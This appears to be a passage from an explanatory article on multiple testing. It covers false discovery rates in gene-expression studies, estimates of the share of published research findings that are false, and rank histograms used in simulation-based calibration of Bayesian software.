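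An older method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, doesn't estimate π₀. The analyst chooses a rate α, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest. The analyst then counts the k smallest as discoveries. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false discoveries is at most α. Storey shows that this is equivalent to his own method with π₀ set to 1. It is therefore more cautious, and at a rate of 5% it finds only 88 genes in the breast tumor data instead of 160.

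### Where the prior comes from

The local rate is a posterior probability, and thousands of similar tests supply the inputs that a single p-value lacks. The analyst can estimate the prior, π₀, from the right-hand side of the histogram and the denominator, f(p), from the histogram's height at p, without estimating f₁ separately.

Efron illustrates this with a study of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. For 17 genes, the difference between the groups was between 3.1 and 3.3 standard errors. He expected 2.68 null genes in that range, so each of the 17 had a probability of about 2.68 / 17, or 16%, of being null. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because the prior comes from the data. A frequentist can accept the 16% as an estimate of the fraction of the 17 genes that are null.

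The same study shows how many non-null genes can go unidentified. Efron estimated that 7% of the genes, or about 422, were not null, but only 51 genes had a local false discovery rate of at most 0.2. The other non-null genes could not be picked out because too many null genes had similar results. He expected that repeating the study would produce another list of about 50 genes, with little overlap with the first.

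### What can go wrong

The 16% applies to each gene only if the genes are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand makes one a better candidate than another. Suppose a typical gene has a 90% prior probability of being null, and its result gives a local rate of 40%. If another gene had only a 50% prior probability of being null because of earlier research, the same result would leave it with a 6.9% posterior probability of being null.

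The method also requires null p-values to be uniformly distributed, and Efron's analysis of the breast tumor study shows how much the results can change when they aren't. He converted the results for 3,226 genes into numbers of standard errors from zero, which should follow a standard normal distribution for null genes. The central peak of the histogram was much wider than that. With the standard normal distribution as the null, the Benjamini–Hochberg method at a false discovery rate of 10% gave 107 discoveries. When Efron instead estimated the null distribution from the central peak, there were none. In a study of HIV, the peak was too narrow, and the same change raised the number of discoveries from 22 to 180.

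Storey and Tibshirani had calculated their p-values by shuffling the tumor samples between the two groups. Efron objects that shuffling can't reveal unrecorded differences between the patients, such as age or general health. It also can't reveal correlations between samples, which he found in the breast tumor data. Breheny and colleagues add that a histogram distorted by correlated samples can look ideal, with a clear peak near 0.

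But Efron's correction also depends on the assumption that at least 90% of genes are null and that most results near zero come from them. If a third of the genes differ slightly between the two kinds of tumor, as Storey and Tibshirani's estimate implies, these small differences would also widen the central peak, and Efron's method would treat real effects as noise. The p-values can't settle this disagreement, but a new study with more patients and carefully balanced groups could.

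Correlation between genes is less damaging on average, but it makes individual studies unreliable. Efron simulated 1,000 studies with correlated genes and a target false discovery rate of 10%. The actual rate averaged 9.1% overall, but it averaged 3% in the 5% of studies with the narrowest central spread and 29% in the 5% with the widest. Storey and Tibshirani expect the problem to fade in large studies because genes tend to interact in small groups, but that argument doesn't apply to a disturbance that affects thousands of genes at once.

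### How many published findings are false?

The same arithmetic applies to a whole field of research. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, and 100 of the effects are real. With a power of 0.8, they detect 80 of the real effects. With a threshold of 0.05, they also get 45 false positives from the other 900 tests. So 45 of the 125 positive results, or 36%, are false.

| Share of effects that are real | Power | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are false |
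|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 20 | 45 | 69% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 8 | 49.5 | 86% |

The 36% is a tail rate, so it averages over results with very different local rates. If all real effects are the same size and the tests are two-sided normal tests, the local rate is about 79% for a p-value just below 0.05 and 8% for a p-value of 0.001.

In 2005 John Ioannidis, a medical researcher, used this kind of calculation to argue that most published research findings are false. He also allowed for bias. For example, if researchers turn one in five of their negative results into positive ones through selective analysis or reporting, the 45 false positives become 216 and the 80 true positives become 84, so 72% of the positive results are false. Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland objected that such a model couldn't prove a claim about most fields,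 although they agreed the underlying problems were serious.

Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek tried to replace these assumptions with data. They collected about 5,000 significant p-values from the abstracts of leading medical journals and estimated from their distribution that 14% of the findings were false. Päll and colleagues call this estimate implausible because it depends on researchers having calculated the p-values correctly and on the abstracts containing an unbiased selection of them. Jager and Leek later revised their conclusion to "likely not >50%". Another estimate of the share of false findings, for observational medical studies, was between 55% and 85%.

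Published p-values are a poor substitute for a complete set. Large ones rarely appear in abstracts, so the part of the histogram that Storey uses to estimate π₀ is missing. Selection also changes the shape of the rest of the histogram. If researchers report only the smallest of 20 independent null p-values, a value near 0 is more than two and a half times as likely as one near 0.05. An analyst could mistake this excess of small values for evidence of real effects.

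Repeating the experiments avoids this problem. Päll and colleagues cite a project that repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent preclinical cancer studies. More than half of the published effects were in the wrong direction or wrongly reported as real. This is stronger evidence than a formula provides, but it covers only one kind of research, and a replication can also miss a real effect.

### Rank histograms

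Bayesians use a similar histogram to check whether their software calculates posterior distributions correctly. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, explain the method, which is known as simulation-based calibration:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior, and treat it as the true value.
2. Simulate a data set from the model with that value.
3. Use the software to draw a sample of, say, 50 values from the posterior given the simulated data.
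4. Count how many of the 50 are below the true value. This count is the true value's rank.
5. Repeat many times and make a histogram of the ranks.

If the software is correct, the histogram should be flat. Given the simulated data, the true value is a random draw from the posterior, so it is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 50, provided the 50 draws are independent. Samantha Cook and colleagues proposed the idea in 2006, and later work corrected their test, which had ignored that ranks are whole numbers. For example, *A Calibration Audit of a Gaia XP White-Dwarf Main-Sequence Binary Catalog* (2026) calculates that with 50 draws, a nominal 90% interval should contain the true value only 88.2% of the time, because it covers 45 of the 51 possible ranks.

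The shape of the histogram helps identify the error. *Amortized Posteriors for Estimation of Material Constitutive Parameters from Multimodal Measurements* (2026) explains that a U shape means the posteriors are too narrow, so the true value is too often near one end or outside them. A hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are too high or too low. *Generative Modeling* (2025) gives an example with simulated Ebola outbreaks. Rank histograms showed errors in three parameters that had been missed by checking how often intervals contained the true value.

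A flat rank histogram doesn't show that the model is true, because all the simulated data come from the model itself. It doesn't guarantee that the software is correct either. If the software ignored the data and always returned draws from the prior, the true value and the 50 draws would still come from the same distribution, and the ranks would be flat. Säilynoja and colleagues recommend also computing the likelihood of the data at the true value and at each posterior draw, then ranking the first among the others, which can reveal this fault. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) adds that each parameter's ranks can be flat even if the software gets the relationships between parameters wrong.

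Errors can also cancel out. If the software overestimates a parameter in one part of the prior's range and underestimates it in another, the combined histogram may be flat. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore propose a version that concentrates on the parameter values that matter for the real data. They draw the "true" value from the posterior given the real data, use that value to simulate a second data set, and fit the model to both data sets together. The histogram of ranks should again be flat.

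They tried this on a model of 50 groups with five observations each, programmed in two mathematically equivalent ways. The original check showed no fault in either version after 500 rounds. The new check showed that one version gave biased results when the groups were very different, and the other when the groups were nearly the same.

The original check can also suggest a fault that doesn't matter for the data being analysed. It did so for a model of hare and lynx populations, but the new check found no fault for the historical data. The prior had allowed combinations of parameters that were hard to compute with but that the real data ruled out. Avoiding them also saved time, as 500 rounds of the new check took 2.5 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for 250 rounds of the original.
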